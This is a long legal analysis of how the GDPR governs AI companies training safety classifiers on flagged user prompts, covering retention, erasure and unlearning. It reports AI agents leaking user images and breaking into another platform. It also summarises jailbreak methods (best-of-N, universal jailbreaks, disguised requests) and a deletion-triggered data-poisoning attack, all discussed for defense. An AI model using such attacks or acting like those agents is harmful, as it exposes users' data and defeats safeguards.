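If the nurse uses the assistant through the hospital's business account, the AI company normally starts out as the hospital's processor. Under Article 28(10), it becomes a controller if it decides for itself to train on a flagged prompt.

The company remains a processor if the hospital tells it to adjust a filter that only the hospital uses, but probably not if the company uses the prompt to train a classifier for all its customers. Even if the hospital allowed that training, the company would probably be a controller, because it would decide why and how to train. The two could also be joint controllers. In its 2025 guidance, the EDPS gives the example of two institutions that develop a recruitment tool together and both supply data for it.

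As a controller, the AI company needs its own legal basis and is directly accountable to the nurse and the patient. It can no longer say that it was following the hospital's instructions.

The hospital has a compatibility problem too, because letting the company use the prompts for its own purposes is a new use of the hospital's data. For scientific research, the EDPB says neither the organization providing the data nor the one receiving them has to carry out the compatibility test. Ordinary classifier training is not exempt, so the hospital would have to apply the test's five factors. The patient gave the information to get treatment, which has little to do with training an AI company's classifier. The data also concern health, and the patient would hardly expect the disclosure.

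The hospital also needs a legal ground and an exception under Article 9 to pass the information on. A hospital that is a public authority cannot rely on legitimate interests for its official tasks. A contract in which the hospital agrees to the training does not meet these requirements, because the hospital cannot give the patient's consent just by signing it. Microsoft asks customers before it uses their prompts to improve its content filter. This is better than training without asking, but a customer that agrees still has to justify its decision.

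The simplest solution is for the contract to rule out such training. Alternatively, the hospital could describe the error to the AI company without sending the conversation, for example "the filter blocks questions about lethal doses from clinical staff".

### Binding the model to a purpose

Purpose limitation under the GDPR applies to personal data, so once a company has trained a model that counts as anonymous, it can use or sell that model for a quite different purpose.

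Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to close this gap in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*. They imagine a research group at a university hospital that trains a model to predict psychiatric conditions from patients' voice recordings. The patients volunteer their data to improve treatment, and both the data and the model are anonymous. The group then sells the model to an insurance company, which uses it on people who call its telephone hotline. This might not harm the patients at all, but it puts the callers at risk, and they had no part in the original project.

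The proposal has two rules. The first would allow a developer to train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. The second would require anyone who trains a model on a dataset, even an anonymized one, to prove why the dataset was originally collected and to keep to that purpose. Developers of models with a high risk of harmful reuse would also have to register with a supervisory authority.

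These rules would be fairly easy to apply to a poisoning detector because its purpose is narrow and obvious. The company could record that purpose, train only on data collected for it, and forbid other uses in its licenses. These steps would also give users who worry about safety training a firmer promise than a policy the company can rewrite.

One objection to purpose limitation is that it prevents unexpected discoveries, which are a major attraction of large datasets. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier acknowledge that most of the literature on big data takes this view. They reply that their version of purpose limitation controls what happens to a finished model, and that people might support data-driven research more readily if they knew nobody could misuse the results.

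Even with that reply, their first rule, read literally, is stricter than the GDPR because it does not allow use for compatible purposes. If the nurse's chat was only meant to answer a question, the company could not train any detector on it, however well it edited the text. A company might respond by announcing very broad purposes from the start, which would make the rule useless.

The rule would also cause problems when a classifier learns from data collected for different purposes, such as flagged chats, purchased examples and public research datasets. If those purposes do not overlap, the developer would have no permitted use for the classifier. A general chatbot has so many uses that its purpose would be either too vague to limit anything or too narrow to be practical. The rule could also block helpful reuse, such as offering a self-harm detector to a crisis line. The proposal is therefore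 most convincing for specialized models that could do serious harm if others used them, which can include safety detectors.

### If police or insurers reuse the detector

A company might train a detector on flagged chats to stop its assistant from helping bomb-makers, then license it to a police force that scans messages on online forums. If the detector is anonymous, the purpose of the original chats does not restrict the licensing. Data protection law would still apply to the forum messages, usually through the EU's separate directive on policing. If the detector still contains personal data, licensing it is a new use of those data, with a very weak link to the nurse's chat.

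Giving the police the chats themselves would need a firmer legal basis. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 2 March 2023, C-268/21, Norra Stockholm Bygg* summarizes a case in which a party to a Swedish civil lawsuit had to produce a staff register that existed for tax inspections. The Court of Justice assessed this change of purpose under Article 6(3) and (4) of the GDPR, which allow for national laws that are necessary and proportionate. By analogy, a statute could authorize police access to some flagged chats even though policing is far from the purpose of the conversation, but a company cannot give itself that authority in its privacy policy.

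Reuse also changes the consequences of a mistake. When a classifier only blocks answers, a false flag wastes some of the user's time. If the police treated every flag as a lead, and the detector made as many mistakes as the one in the earlier example, more than nine in ten of those leads would be harmless conversations. A flagging threshold that suits a chatbot could therefore be dangerous in an investigation. The training labels might also record breaches of a company's rules rather than crimes.

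Profiling raises similar concerns. An insurer could run a self-harm detector on applicants' e-mails and charge some of them more. The GDPR would apply when the insurer scored a person. But as Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier observe about the voice model, people who want insurance often have little choice but to agree.

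## How much flagged data may be kept, and for how long?

Even where a company may train on flagged prompts, the GDPR limits how many it can use and how long it can keep them. Published experiments suggest that a safety system can learn a new kind of attack from a few real examples, with synthetic or public data making up the rest of the training set. This supports keeping a small set of confirmed attacks, but does little to justify keeping every flagged chat for two years, as Anthropic's retention policy allows. No known ruling sets a number of prompts or months, so these conclusions are inferences from the GDPR's general principles of data minimisation and storage limitation.

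The GDPR's data minimization principle restricts how much flagged data a company may keep, and its storage limitation principle restricts how long the company may keep it. Recital 39 adds that a company should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose by other means, and should set time limits for deleting the data or reviewing whether it still needs them. Under the accountability principle, the company must be able to show that it complies with these requirements.

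### Would less data protect as well?

A company can find out how much flagged data it needs by training one classifier on synthetic data alone and others with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 flagged prompts added, then comparing them on recent attacks that none of them has seen. If the results stop improving at 1,000 prompts, the company has no good reason to train on 10,000. The comparison requires some real attacks, so a company may need a small test set of real prompts even if it turns out to need none for training.

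Each published study tests part of this question. The strongest evidence for doing without users' prompts comes from the first Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues trained on synthetic data. They varied the generated requests and answers by translating and rephrasing them and by applying known jailbreak techniques. They also gave a model descriptions of known techniques and had it write new attacks, some spread over several messages.

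The researchers then invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. The attackers had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field, and use it to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody had obtained all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. In automated tests, a later version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts not used in training, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers.

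A company can therefore build a strong detector for a narrow field without its users' conversations. But Sharma and colleagues did not train a second classifier with real prompts added, so their results don't show how much these would have helped. Chemical weapons are also a relatively easy subject for written rules, because experts can list the dangerous steps. Harassment and fraud depend more on context, and synthetic examples of them may be less realistic.

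Another limit is that the model writing the attacks worked from techniques people had already discovered, so the synthetic data can miss attacks that nobody has imagined. This is a practical problem, because two broad families of attacks were later found that got past these classifiers.

### How many real examples does a new attack require?

*Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) tested ways to defend against a new attack once someone has observed it. In its method, a language model uses a few examples of the attack to write many similar ones, which then serve as training data. The best of the five defenses tested used this data to retrain a classifier that reads users' prompts. After seeing one example of each attack strategy, the classifier cut the success rate of those strategies by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of variants it had not seen by a factor of more than 15.

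The models in that study are now old, but its design is relevant to data minimization. If a company can generate hundreds of synthetic examples from one confirmed example, it has little reason to collect every real conversation that uses the same trick. The result fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that a few examples of an attack helped far more than examples of a different attack.

A company still needs a first example of each technique, which it can get by paying testers, following public forums and using flagged prompts from people who allow training. These sources may miss the methods of a determined attacker, who has little reason to sell or publish one that works. This is the best argument for using flagged prompts from people who have opted out, but it justifies searching those prompts for new techniques, not storing thousands of copies of known ones.

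Public examples may be enough to train against some attacks. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained models with 100 harmful requests from a public collection and disguised versions from other public datasets. One request asked for a phishing script, and a disguised version asked for a film scene in which a scammer tricks a victim.

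The researchers started with two copies of the same model. The first, the teacher, saw the plain request and never changed. The second, the student, saw the disguised request and wrote an answer. For each token of that answer, meaning a word or part of a word, they calculated

δ = log P(token | disguised request, student) − log P(token | plain request, teacher)

where both probabilities also take account of the answer so far. Training reduces this difference on average, so the student learns to treat the disguised request as the teacher treats the plain one, usually by refusing it.

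They tested three openly available models on 100 other harmful requests. For each trained model, they also trained an attacking model to find disguises that worked against it. The defense still worked about 99% of the time. It is unclear how much better this is than the older method, because the abstract says the older method blocked 87% of attacks, while the introduction says the attacks succeeded in 87% of the test cases.

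This method teaches a model to recognize disguised requests, but it works only if the model already refuses the plain version. It would not help with a kind of harm the developers have overlooked. It also changes the main model, so it doesn't show how many examples a separate classifier needs.

### When do more examples stop helping?

Wu and Wei measured how the performance of safety probes depends on the number of labeled examples, from 32 to a million. They used six datasets, all built from public sources. The most detailed results are for a probe that judges whether a statement is true. For one family of models, the formula that best fits the results with a single fitted number per model is

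share of the possible improvement = D / (D + D₀)

where D is the number of labeled examples and D₀ is the number that brings half of the improvement. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, needed 8,200 examples to get halfway. The largest, with 72 billion, needed only 240.

The formula implies sharply diminishing returns. For the largest model, it gives roughly these values. An error of 0.06 means the probe would rank a true and a false statement in the wrong order 6% of the time.

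| Labeled examples | Share of possible improvement | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 2,160 | 90% | 0.10 |
| 23,760 | 99% | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.06 |

A company that found a similar curve for attacks would struggle to justify keeping a million flagged prompts when 24,000 examples worked almost as well. But the numbers in the table are for judging truth, and Wu and Wei found that they differ between tasks. On a service with millions of users, even a small difference in error can mean thousands of false flags. More examples of familiar attacks also may not help with an unfamiliar one.

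By this measure, no single prompt is necessary. Removing any one prompt, such as the nurse's question, from a set of 24,000 would make no noticeable difference. The company therefore has to justify the size of the whole collection.

*GDPR & AI*, an AI industry position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, argues for a more generous reading of the law. It says that the size of a dataset is essential for a model's quality and safety, and that minimization does not necessarily mean using little data. The paper is right about minimization, since the GDPR sets no maximum. Its claim about size is more convincing for a general language model, which learns from an enormous range of text, than for a probe whose performance levels off. The paper also warns against making assumptions about which data a model needs, which is a good reason to test the need before collecting the data.

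### Which parts of a conversation are necessary?

Minimization also applies within each conversation. A classifier may need all ten messages of a conversation to recognize an attack that develops gradually across them. But when the attack is in one message, the company usually has no reason to put the other nine in a training set, even though Anthropic's help page allows it to use the whole related conversation.

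Automatic editing can remove useful data. According to *GDPR & AI*, a filter for one kind of identifier also deleted numerical coordinates that a model needed to understand geometry. Some jailbreaks replace letters with numbers, and a filter that mistakes them for phone numbers could delete the attack. A person should therefore check the edited examples, at least for a small set of confirmed attacks.

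Another option, suggested in the EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping, is for a company to replace some or all of the data it has collected with synthetic data where feasible. For flagged prompts, this would mean writing new examples that use the same trick as the original prompt, then deleting the original. The new examples must not repeat details that identify someone.

Private messages need particular care. If an AI agent reads an e-mail containing an attacker's hidden instructions, the flagged record may include the rest of the user's inbox. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published in Ireland on December 4, calls AI training on private communications a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR. Several companies that had planned to train on data their agents extracted from private messages promised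 the regulator that they would not.

The statement's wording leaves no obvious exception for safety training, so a company should assume that it can't put an inbox into a training set just because one message contained an attack. It could instead write a synthetic e-mail with similar hidden instructions. However, the statement is not a formal decision against a company, and it doesn't mention safety classifiers or say whether a conversation with an assistant counts as a private communication.

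### Keeping data to detect attacks

Anthropic set its 30-day rule because some misuse becomes visible only when a company compares several requests. One example it gives is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends many slightly different versions of a forbidden request until one gets through.

Suppose each version has a 0.1% chance of success. The probability that at least one of 1,000 versions succeeds is

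1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

A system that deleted every prompt immediately could miss a pattern of failed attempts at misuse, because each one may look like a clumsy or badly typed question. It could also miss a user who splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions and asks them over several weeks.

This is a serious argument against immediate deletion, but companies don't always need to store the text. To catch best-of-N attacks, a company could store fingerprints that show when two prompts are nearly identical, and count how many similar prompts an account sends. A divided project is harder to catch without the text, because the danger lies in the combined content of the questions.

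Detecting attacks and training a model require different data. A detection system compares requests, so it needs a link between them, usually the account, and it needs to look at prompts that seemed harmless when sent. It mostly needs recent data. A training set needs labeled text from only a small share of the traffic, and generally doesn't need the account. If a company stores one copy for both purposes, it will keep account information longer than training requires, or more text than detection requires. Storing two copies with separate deletion dates would avoid this.

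Anthropic made a similar distinction when it introduced the 30-day rule for business customers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic promised not to train new Claude models on the retained data or use it for anything other than safety. The promise is useful but incomplete, because it would arguably still let Anthropic train a separate safety classifier on the data.

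Later events weakened the case that Anthropic had to hold the data itself. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic changed the rule less than three months after introducing it, following complaints from businesses. Meanwhile, OpenAI had announced a system for monitoring safety without keeping customers' prompts and outputs. A company that offers large customers a less intrusive alternative will find it harder to tell a regulator that none exists for everyone else, although a change made under commercial pressure doesn't prove that the alternatives protect equally well.

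### What can go wrong with stored data

Any copy a company keeps can leak, even one without names. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted images from ChatGPT users on outside websites. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reports that the agents had sent out data from OpenAI's internal training and testing systems. OpenAI counted 53 instances. The links were not publicly listed, and by the time of the announcement the company had got most of the images removed, but some were still online.

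OpenAI's agents leaked 53 user images, which the company called "not an appropriate use of this data". According to *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026), the leaks happened before OpenAI added new safeguards in response to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI declined to say when the agents posted the images or whether they showed real people. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) notes that 53 could be the number of images or of users, some of whom may have uploaded several images. The same article says the users had agreed to training, whereas Mills says they had not opted out, which is a weaker form of permission. Nothing in the reports suggests that OpenAI had flagged the images as possible misuse.

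The incident is still relevant to flagged prompts because the images had already gone through de-identification. OpenAI removes account details before training and filters out names, contact information and account numbers. But three people familiar with the company's practices saw a risk that some identifying information would remain and that agents would leak it, according to *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. A face in a photograph can also identify someone without a name.

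Because the images were de-identified, OpenAI says it cannot link them back to users' accounts. This protects the users from anyone who finds an image, but presumably also prevents OpenAI from warning the people affected.

If OpenAI had kept fewer images in systems its agents could reach, the agents would have had fewer to post. The same applies to flagged chats, except that users cannot keep them out of Anthropic's training data by opting out, as they could have done with their images at OpenAI. A company should consider this risk when deciding how long to keep a training set, especially if AI agents can access its research systems.

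### Does a legal ground allow unlimited reuse?

The closest ruling on how widely a company can reuse personal data over time is *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21), which the Court of Justice decided on October 4, 2024. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had complained that Facebook showed him advertisements aimed at gay people, although his profile did not mention his sexual orientation. Austria's Supreme Court asked whether Meta could use all the personal data it held about him for targeted advertising.

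The Court of Justice held that data minimization prevents a social network from combining and analyzing everything it has collected about a person, on and off its platform, for targeted advertising without a time limit and without distinguishing between types of data. It treated unlimited storage for that purpose as a disproportionate interference with users' rights. It did not set a maximum period and left the national court to assess what was necessary.

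Safety training differs from advertising in ways that favor AI companies. Preventing a poisoning matters more than selling products, flagged chats are a small part of what users write, and a two-year limit does set an end date. But Anthropic reserves the right to keep chats for as long as it needs to combat violations. Attackers will probably never stop trying to misuse AI systems, so if that need alone justified keeping a chat, Anthropic could keep it indefinitely.

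The court's other concern, the failure to distinguish between types of data, may be harder to address. Keeping every flagged chat for the same length of time treats the nurse's question about a heart drug like a confirmed attempt to build a weapon. By analogy with *Schrems v Meta*, a company should group flagged chats by how sensitive they are and why it needs them, then set a retention period for each group.

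### Thirty days, two years and seven years

A retention period of about 30 days has the best justification, because it gives a company time to find repeated attempts, review doubtful flags and correct mistakes. However, Anthropic has publicly explained why it has to compare requests, but not why the comparison takes 30 days. The company could test whether it needs 30 days by measuring the time between the first and last request in confirmed attacks. If nearly all of them lasted less than ten days, 30 would be hard to defend for ordinary traffic.

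Some chats need to be kept longer. According to an Anthropic support page, this can happen to business data from the company's most capable models if the data is under a safety investigation or if the law requires it, for example through a court order. An investigation is a much better reason than an automated flag, because it concerns particular data and eventually ends.

A company could need to keep the text of some confirmed attacks for two years to defend a ban, recognize someone who returns under a new account, or retrain its classifiers. The last reason has some technical support, because each new model needs a new probe, and the company has to run the examples through that model to train the probe.

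None of this justifies keeping every flagged consumer chat for two years. For retraining, the company can use edited or synthetic examples with no link to an account. If a reviewer finds that the nurse did nothing wrong, the company no longer needs the chat for enforcement. It might still want an edited copy to correct its classifier, but it could delete the original as soon as it has made that copy. If nobody has reviewed a flag after several months, the company should review it or delete the chat, because the delay suggests that the chat is not important to an investigation.

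The periods also appear to have changed little as the technology developed. A 2024 version of Anthropic's retention page already listed two years for flagged prompts and seven for classification scores. Anthropic explained these choices there only with general criteria, such as the nature of the data and the company's legitimate interests. It has since cut the period for feedback, though, from ten years to five. The company may have detailed internal reasons for the other two periods, but its public pages do not give them.

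Seven years is the hardest period to justify. A long record could help a company recognize repeated serious misuse or defend itself in a lawsuit. But limitation periods for lawsuits vary, and they would not normally require the company to keep a score for every user who was once flagged.

Scores also become less meaningful with age. A high score from June 2026 could reflect a rule that Anthropic dropped two months later, when it updated Fable 5's biology safeguards. If that score still influenced how Anthropic treated the nurse's account in 2033, the nurse would be disadvantaged by a question the newer classifier might have allowed. To study long-term trends, the company could keep monthly totals for each type of misuse and delete the individual scores.

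## What happens when a user objects or asks for erasure?

A user can normally stop a company from training on a flagged prompt by objecting and giving personal reasons, unless the company proves a compelling need for that particular prompt. Deleting the stored chat and the copy in the training set is then fairly simple. Changing a model already trained on the prompt is harder, but the company often does not have to do so. No known ruling concerns an erasure request for a flagged prompt, so these conclusions rest on the text of the GDPR, regulators' guidance and a ruling about credit records.

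Suppose the nurse in Ghent learns about the flag, asks the company to delete the conversation and everything made from it, and objects to any further training.

### Two rights and who has to prove what

Article 17 gives people a right to have data about them erased, but only if one of six grounds applies. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists these grounds. Three could help the nurse: the company no longer needs the data, the company processed it unlawfully, or the nurse has successfully objected. The company can refuse if it needs the data for one of five reasons: freedom of expression, a legal obligation or public task, public health, research and archiving, or legal claims.

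Article 21 lets people object to processing based on legitimate interests, on grounds relating to their particular situation. The ICO's *Right to object*, guidance from the United Kingdom's data protection authority, says people must give specific reasons. The nurse has good reasons, including a duty of confidentiality to the patient and the damage that a record resembling a murder plan could do to a nursing career. Under Article 21, the company must then stop processing the data unless it "demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds" that override the nurse's interests, or it needs the data for legal claims.

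The word "demonstrates" puts the burden of proof on the company. Bird & Bird's *Rights to object* points out that the older EU directive required the person to demonstrate compelling grounds instead. Under the accountability principle, a company that relies on an exception to erasure must also be able to justify doing so.

While the company considers the objection, the nurse can demand under Article 18 that it restrict its use of the chat. The company may then store the chat but generally may not train on it. It must respond within one month, with up to two more months if the request is complex.

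Many organizations handle such requests poorly. In 2025, 32 European authorities examined how organizations deal with erasure requests, and 764 organizations responded. The EDPB rated overall compliance as "average". Some organizations seemed to apply exceptions without looking at the individual request, and some refused erasure by citing legitimate interests without documenting how they had weighed those interests.

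### Can the safety exception survive an objection?

Anthropic's safety exception applies to every flagged chat by default, but it is not enough to reject an individual user's objection. Article 21 requires reasons that outweigh the interests of the person who objected, and a company cannot remove the right to object through its privacy policy.

The word "compelling" also suggests a higher standard than the ordinary legitimate-interests balancing test. A company may have a good case for training on flagged chats in general and still fail to overcome the nurse's objection. It would have to explain why it needs that particular prompt, even though removing one example from 24,000 makes no noticeable difference to a classifier. The company would have a stronger case for keeping a confirmed attack that uses a new technique, because it may have no other example. It would still have to show that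 a rewritten version would not work as well.

Switching off training might count as an objection under Article 21. The nurse gave no reasons when using the switch, which counts against this reading. But Article 21(5) allows people to object by automated means, and the Data Protection Commission's *The right to object to processing of personal data* says that companies must offer an online way to object when they process data online. If the switch is the only such way that users can easily find, a regulator might treat using it as an objection. It is safer for a company to put a separate form for flagged chats beside the switch.

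Changing the legal ground would not help a company much. Anthropic also lists scientific research as a ground for training, but Article 21(6) of the GDPR lets people object to research as well, unless it is necessary for a task carried out in the public interest. A private company's classifier training would rarely meet that condition.

According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's July 2026 policy warns that people's rights "are limited" and that handling requests about its training dataset is complex. Both statements are fair. However, complexity can only justify answering a request later, because it is not one of the five exceptions to erasure.

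The Digital Omnibus could change the nurse's position. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains that the Commission wanted to confirm legitimate interests as a ground for developing AI and to add an unconditional right to object. The nurse could then object without giving reasons, and the company could not refuse by citing compelling grounds, so a safety exception would probably fail against anyone who objected. PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections* reports that the two EU data protection bodies found the draft unclear, partly because the unconditional right appeared in the recitals.

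The member states chose a weaker version in October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) says that their text would apply the Article 21 right to object to all AI processing, whatever its legal ground. noyb's *AI* (2026), a critical statement by Max Schrems' privacy organization, argues that the reference to Article 21 adds nothing because the article applies anyway. For flagged prompts, noyb is largely right, because companies mainly rely on legitimate interests, which Article 21 already covers. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

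### The chat, the training copy and the score

The nurse's request covers several things that the company stores separately. The table compares the likely outcome for the nurse with the likely outcome for someone whose attack a reviewer has confirmed. These outcomes are inferences.

| What the company holds | The nurse | Confirmed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Stored chat | Delete after a prompt review | May keep for a limited time for a dispute or ban |
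| Training copy | Delete | May keep an edited copy if the technique is new |
| Flag and score | Delete | May keep while they support a ban |
| Trained model | Usually no change to a small classifier | The same |

Anthropic may keep a flagged chat for up to two years, even if the user deletes it in the app. If the user makes a formal request, the company must give a reason for keeping the chat. If nobody has reviewed the flag, the company can restrict the chat and review it promptly. Once a reviewer clears the nurse, the vague possibility of a future lawsuit is a poor basis for the legal-claims exception. The exception for legal obligations applies only if EU or national law requires the company to keep the data, so the company's own retention schedule does not count.

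Backups complicate deletion. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepts that changing a backup is not always advisable, but expects organizations to track erasure requests and reapply them when they restore a system. Otherwise, restoring a backup could bring back a deleted chat.

The research exception is the most plausible defense for keeping the training copy. It applies only if erasure is likely to make the research impossible or seriously impair it, which is hard to argue when the request covers one example in a large set. In its guidance for EU institutions, the EDPS says that removing a data point from a massive training dataset is unlikely to stop a model from performing its task. A company claiming that thousands of requests together could spoil the dataset would need evidence that this is happening.

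Replacing the nurse's account number with a code is not erasure either. The EDPB found that some organizations answered erasure requests with basic pseudonymization or partial masking, which it said does not meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion. The company must also look for other copies of the prompt. If it sent the prompt to a labeling vendor, Article 19 requires it to pass on the erasure request unless this is impossible or involves disproportionate effort. If it used the prompt to write synthetic variants, it must check whether any of them repeat the patient's details.

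Anthropic keeps classification scores for up to seven years, so the score can outlast all the other data. The Court of Justice considered a similar retention problem in a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA kept records of people's release from their remaining debts for three years, although the public insolvency register deleted them after six months. The Court ruled out the longer storage. It also held that people can have such data erased if they object and the agency has no overriding grounds that exceptionally justify keeping it.

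A credit record and a safety score both affect how a company treats someone later. The comparison is limited because German law set the six-month period for the public register, and no law sets one for safety scores. But it supports the objection of a nurse who asks why a mistaken suspicion should remain on an account for years. If the company has cleared the chat, it can hardly show a compelling need to keep the score.

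The patient may have a simpler route to erasure. If the company had no Article 9 exception for using the patient's health information, it processed the data unlawfully, and the patient can ask for erasure without any weighing of interests. However, the patient probably does not know that the conversation exists.

### When the company cannot find the examples

A company that separates flagged content from the user ID before training, as Anthropic says it does, may tell the nurse that it no longer knows which examples to delete.

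Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company does not have to keep extra information just to be able to identify people. If it demonstrates that it cannot identify the person making a request, the rights in Articles 15 to 20, including erasure, do not apply unless that person supplies information that makes identification possible. The right to object is in Article 21, outside that range, but Article 12(2) lets the company refuse an objection if it demonstrates that it cannot identify the person.

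The nurse can supply the missing information by sending the text of the conversation. A search for one unusual sentence would quickly find an unedited copy. The EDPS considers it good practice to tell people what additional information would help, so a company should not simply reply that it cannot find anything.

Anthropic's right to re-identify flagged content makes the defense harder to use. A company that can trace a prompt to an account in order to ban someone will struggle to show that it cannot trace the same prompt to honor a request. While it still has the original chat, it can also search the training set for the same text, which weakens any argument that it can only trace a suspicious text to an account.

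The defense becomes stronger after the company deletes the original, especially if an editor has rewritten the training copy. A company that deletes the nurse's chat first may lose its only means of finding the copies, so it should trace them before deleting anything.

The EDPS recommends keeping records of where data have gone, to help people exercise their rights. But these records also preserve a link between people and their data that would otherwise be removed under data minimization. One compromise is to give each training example a random code, keep the table matching codes to users away from the training team, and destroy the table when the period for objections ends. The EDPB suggests a reasonable delay between collecting a dataset and using it, so that people can exercise their rights before training. The delay would help the nurse only if the company disclosed that it had flagged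 the chat.

To handle a request from the patient, the company would have to search flagged chats for the patient's name. It may ask for proof of identity first, since a stranger could make the same request to find out whether somebody had discussed the patient with a chatbot. If software has already replaced the name with a placeholder, the search will find nothing, and Article 11 will probably protect the company.

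### Attackers who ask for deletion

An attacker could send hundreds of versions of a request for instructions to make a nerve agent, get a partial answer, and then demand that the company erase the account and everything in it. If the company complied at once, it would lose the evidence for a ban and perhaps its only example of a new technique.

Under the GDPR, the rights to object and to erasure both have an exception for legal claims, which applies when a user disputes a ban or the company has specific reasons to expect a lawsuit. Preventing a confirmed attacker from returning could also count as a compelling ground. These reasons support keeping evidence but not, by themselves, training on it.

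A broad exception would mostly affect innocent users. In the earlier example, the classifier flagged 950 attacks and 9,990 harmless conversations. If users in both groups were equally likely to request deletion, a rule that refused erasure for every flagged chat would reject requests from more than ten innocent users for each attacker.

Under a narrower exception, the company could refuse immediate deletion only if a reviewer has confirmed an attack, or if a review is under way and will end by a fixed date. It would keep only the relevant messages, move them to restricted storage, and block their use in training. It would also set a deletion date and tell the user why it refused. Article 12 already requires the company to explain a refusal and to tell the user how to complain to an authority. If a full explanation would show an attacker how detection works, the company can name the rule the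 attacker broke without describing the detector.

A new technique need not disappear with the attacker's chat, because the company can train on synthetic versions of it instead.

Deletion requests can be part of an attack. In *Hidden Poison*, first released in 2022, Di and colleagues added two groups of examples to the training data of image classifiers. The first group would have made the classifier mislabel a chosen picture, but the second canceled that effect, so the classifier behaved normally until the researchers asked for the second group to be removed. Doing this to a safety classifier would be harder because the attacker would have to predict which prompts the company selects and how it labels them. Still, a company should test a classifier as carefully after a batch of deletions as after adding new data.

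### Does the trained model have to change?

An erasure request usually does not require deleting or changing a model that does not contain the person's data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says an EU institution has to delete or change a model trained on the data only if the model itself contains the data or someone can use it to infer them. If erasure affects the model, the institution may have to retrain it. A company could reasonably follow the same approach.

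Deleting the nurse's example from the training set will often be enough for a probe that outputs only a score, since the next version of the probe will be trained without it. Deletion won't be enough for a chatbot that can repeat the patient's diagnosis.

Developers could respond to that risk by blocking the diagnosis in the chatbot's answers. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a 2024 paper by Cooper and colleagues, explains that this differs from deletion because a filter can suppress an output while the information stays in the model. Even if a developer completely removes one training example, the model may still produce the same information because it learned it from another example or inferred it from related facts. The paper concludes that technical unlearning alone cannot deliver everything the law may expect of deletion.

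The distinction matters for the nurse's request. Removing the conversation from training would satisfy a request about that conversation, but the model might still answer questions about the patient's illness if relatives had also discussed it with the assistant. The patient would want those answers to stop, whatever their source.

EU lawmakers may accept suppression instead of erasure in some cases. KIberblick reports that under the member states' position, a company that found leftover health data in its training material would have to delete the data or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This is still a proposal, it concerns sensitive data, and it does not currently create an exception to Article 17.

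### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning removes or reduces the influence of chosen training examples on a trained model. The most reliable method is to delete the examples and retrain from scratch. The new model is never trained on them, so nobody has to estimate how much of their influence remains.

*Machine Unlearning*, a 2021 paper by Bourtoule and colleagues, describes a way to get the same guarantee with less computation. The method is called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer divides the data into separate shards, trains one small model on each, and combines the models' answers by a vote or an average. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves the model after each slice. To remove an example, the developer goes back to the last version saved before that example was added and retrains only that shard's model from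 there.

Suppose a company divides 24,000 flagged prompts equally among 20 shards, and ten users ask it to delete one prompt each. If the prompts are spread at random, a given shard has about a 95% chance of not containing any particular one of them. The expected number of shards to retrain is

20 × (1 − 0.95^10) ≈ 8

The company therefore retrains about eight shards, which is 40% of the work of starting over, and slices may reduce that further. The advantage shrinks as requests accumulate. With 100 deletions, the same formula gives 19.9 of the 20 shards, so the company would save almost no work compared with retraining everything.

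In experiments by Bourtoule and colleagues, SISA made unlearning 4.63 times as fast on a dataset of purchases, but only 1.36 times as fast on a harder image-recognition task. Splitting the data can also reduce accuracy, because each model learns from fewer examples. This could be a serious drawback for an adaptive safety system. If the company has only five examples of a new attack, at most five of the 20 models will be trained on one, and the rest could outvote them.

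Approximate methods change the existing model instead of retraining it. In a simple version, the developer continues training to minimize

L(keep) − λ · L(forget)

where L is the model's error on each group of examples and λ controls how strongly the method pushes it to forget. The model stays accurate on the examples to keep and gets worse on those to forget. This costs far less than retraining, but it does not guarantee that the information is gone.

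*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) reports that unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness left an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to remove. That figure rose to 83% after the researchers rounded the models' weights to four bits each, a common way to save memory. The unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding reversed much of it.

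Unlearning can also leave detectable traces. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a 2025 paper, classifiers identified unlearned language models from their answers with over 90% accuracy when the questions concerned the forgotten subject. In the nurse's case, a detectable gap around one patient's name could itself be a clue. Newer methods may do better, but a company that relies on an approximate method should test whether compression, further training or clever questioning brings the information back.

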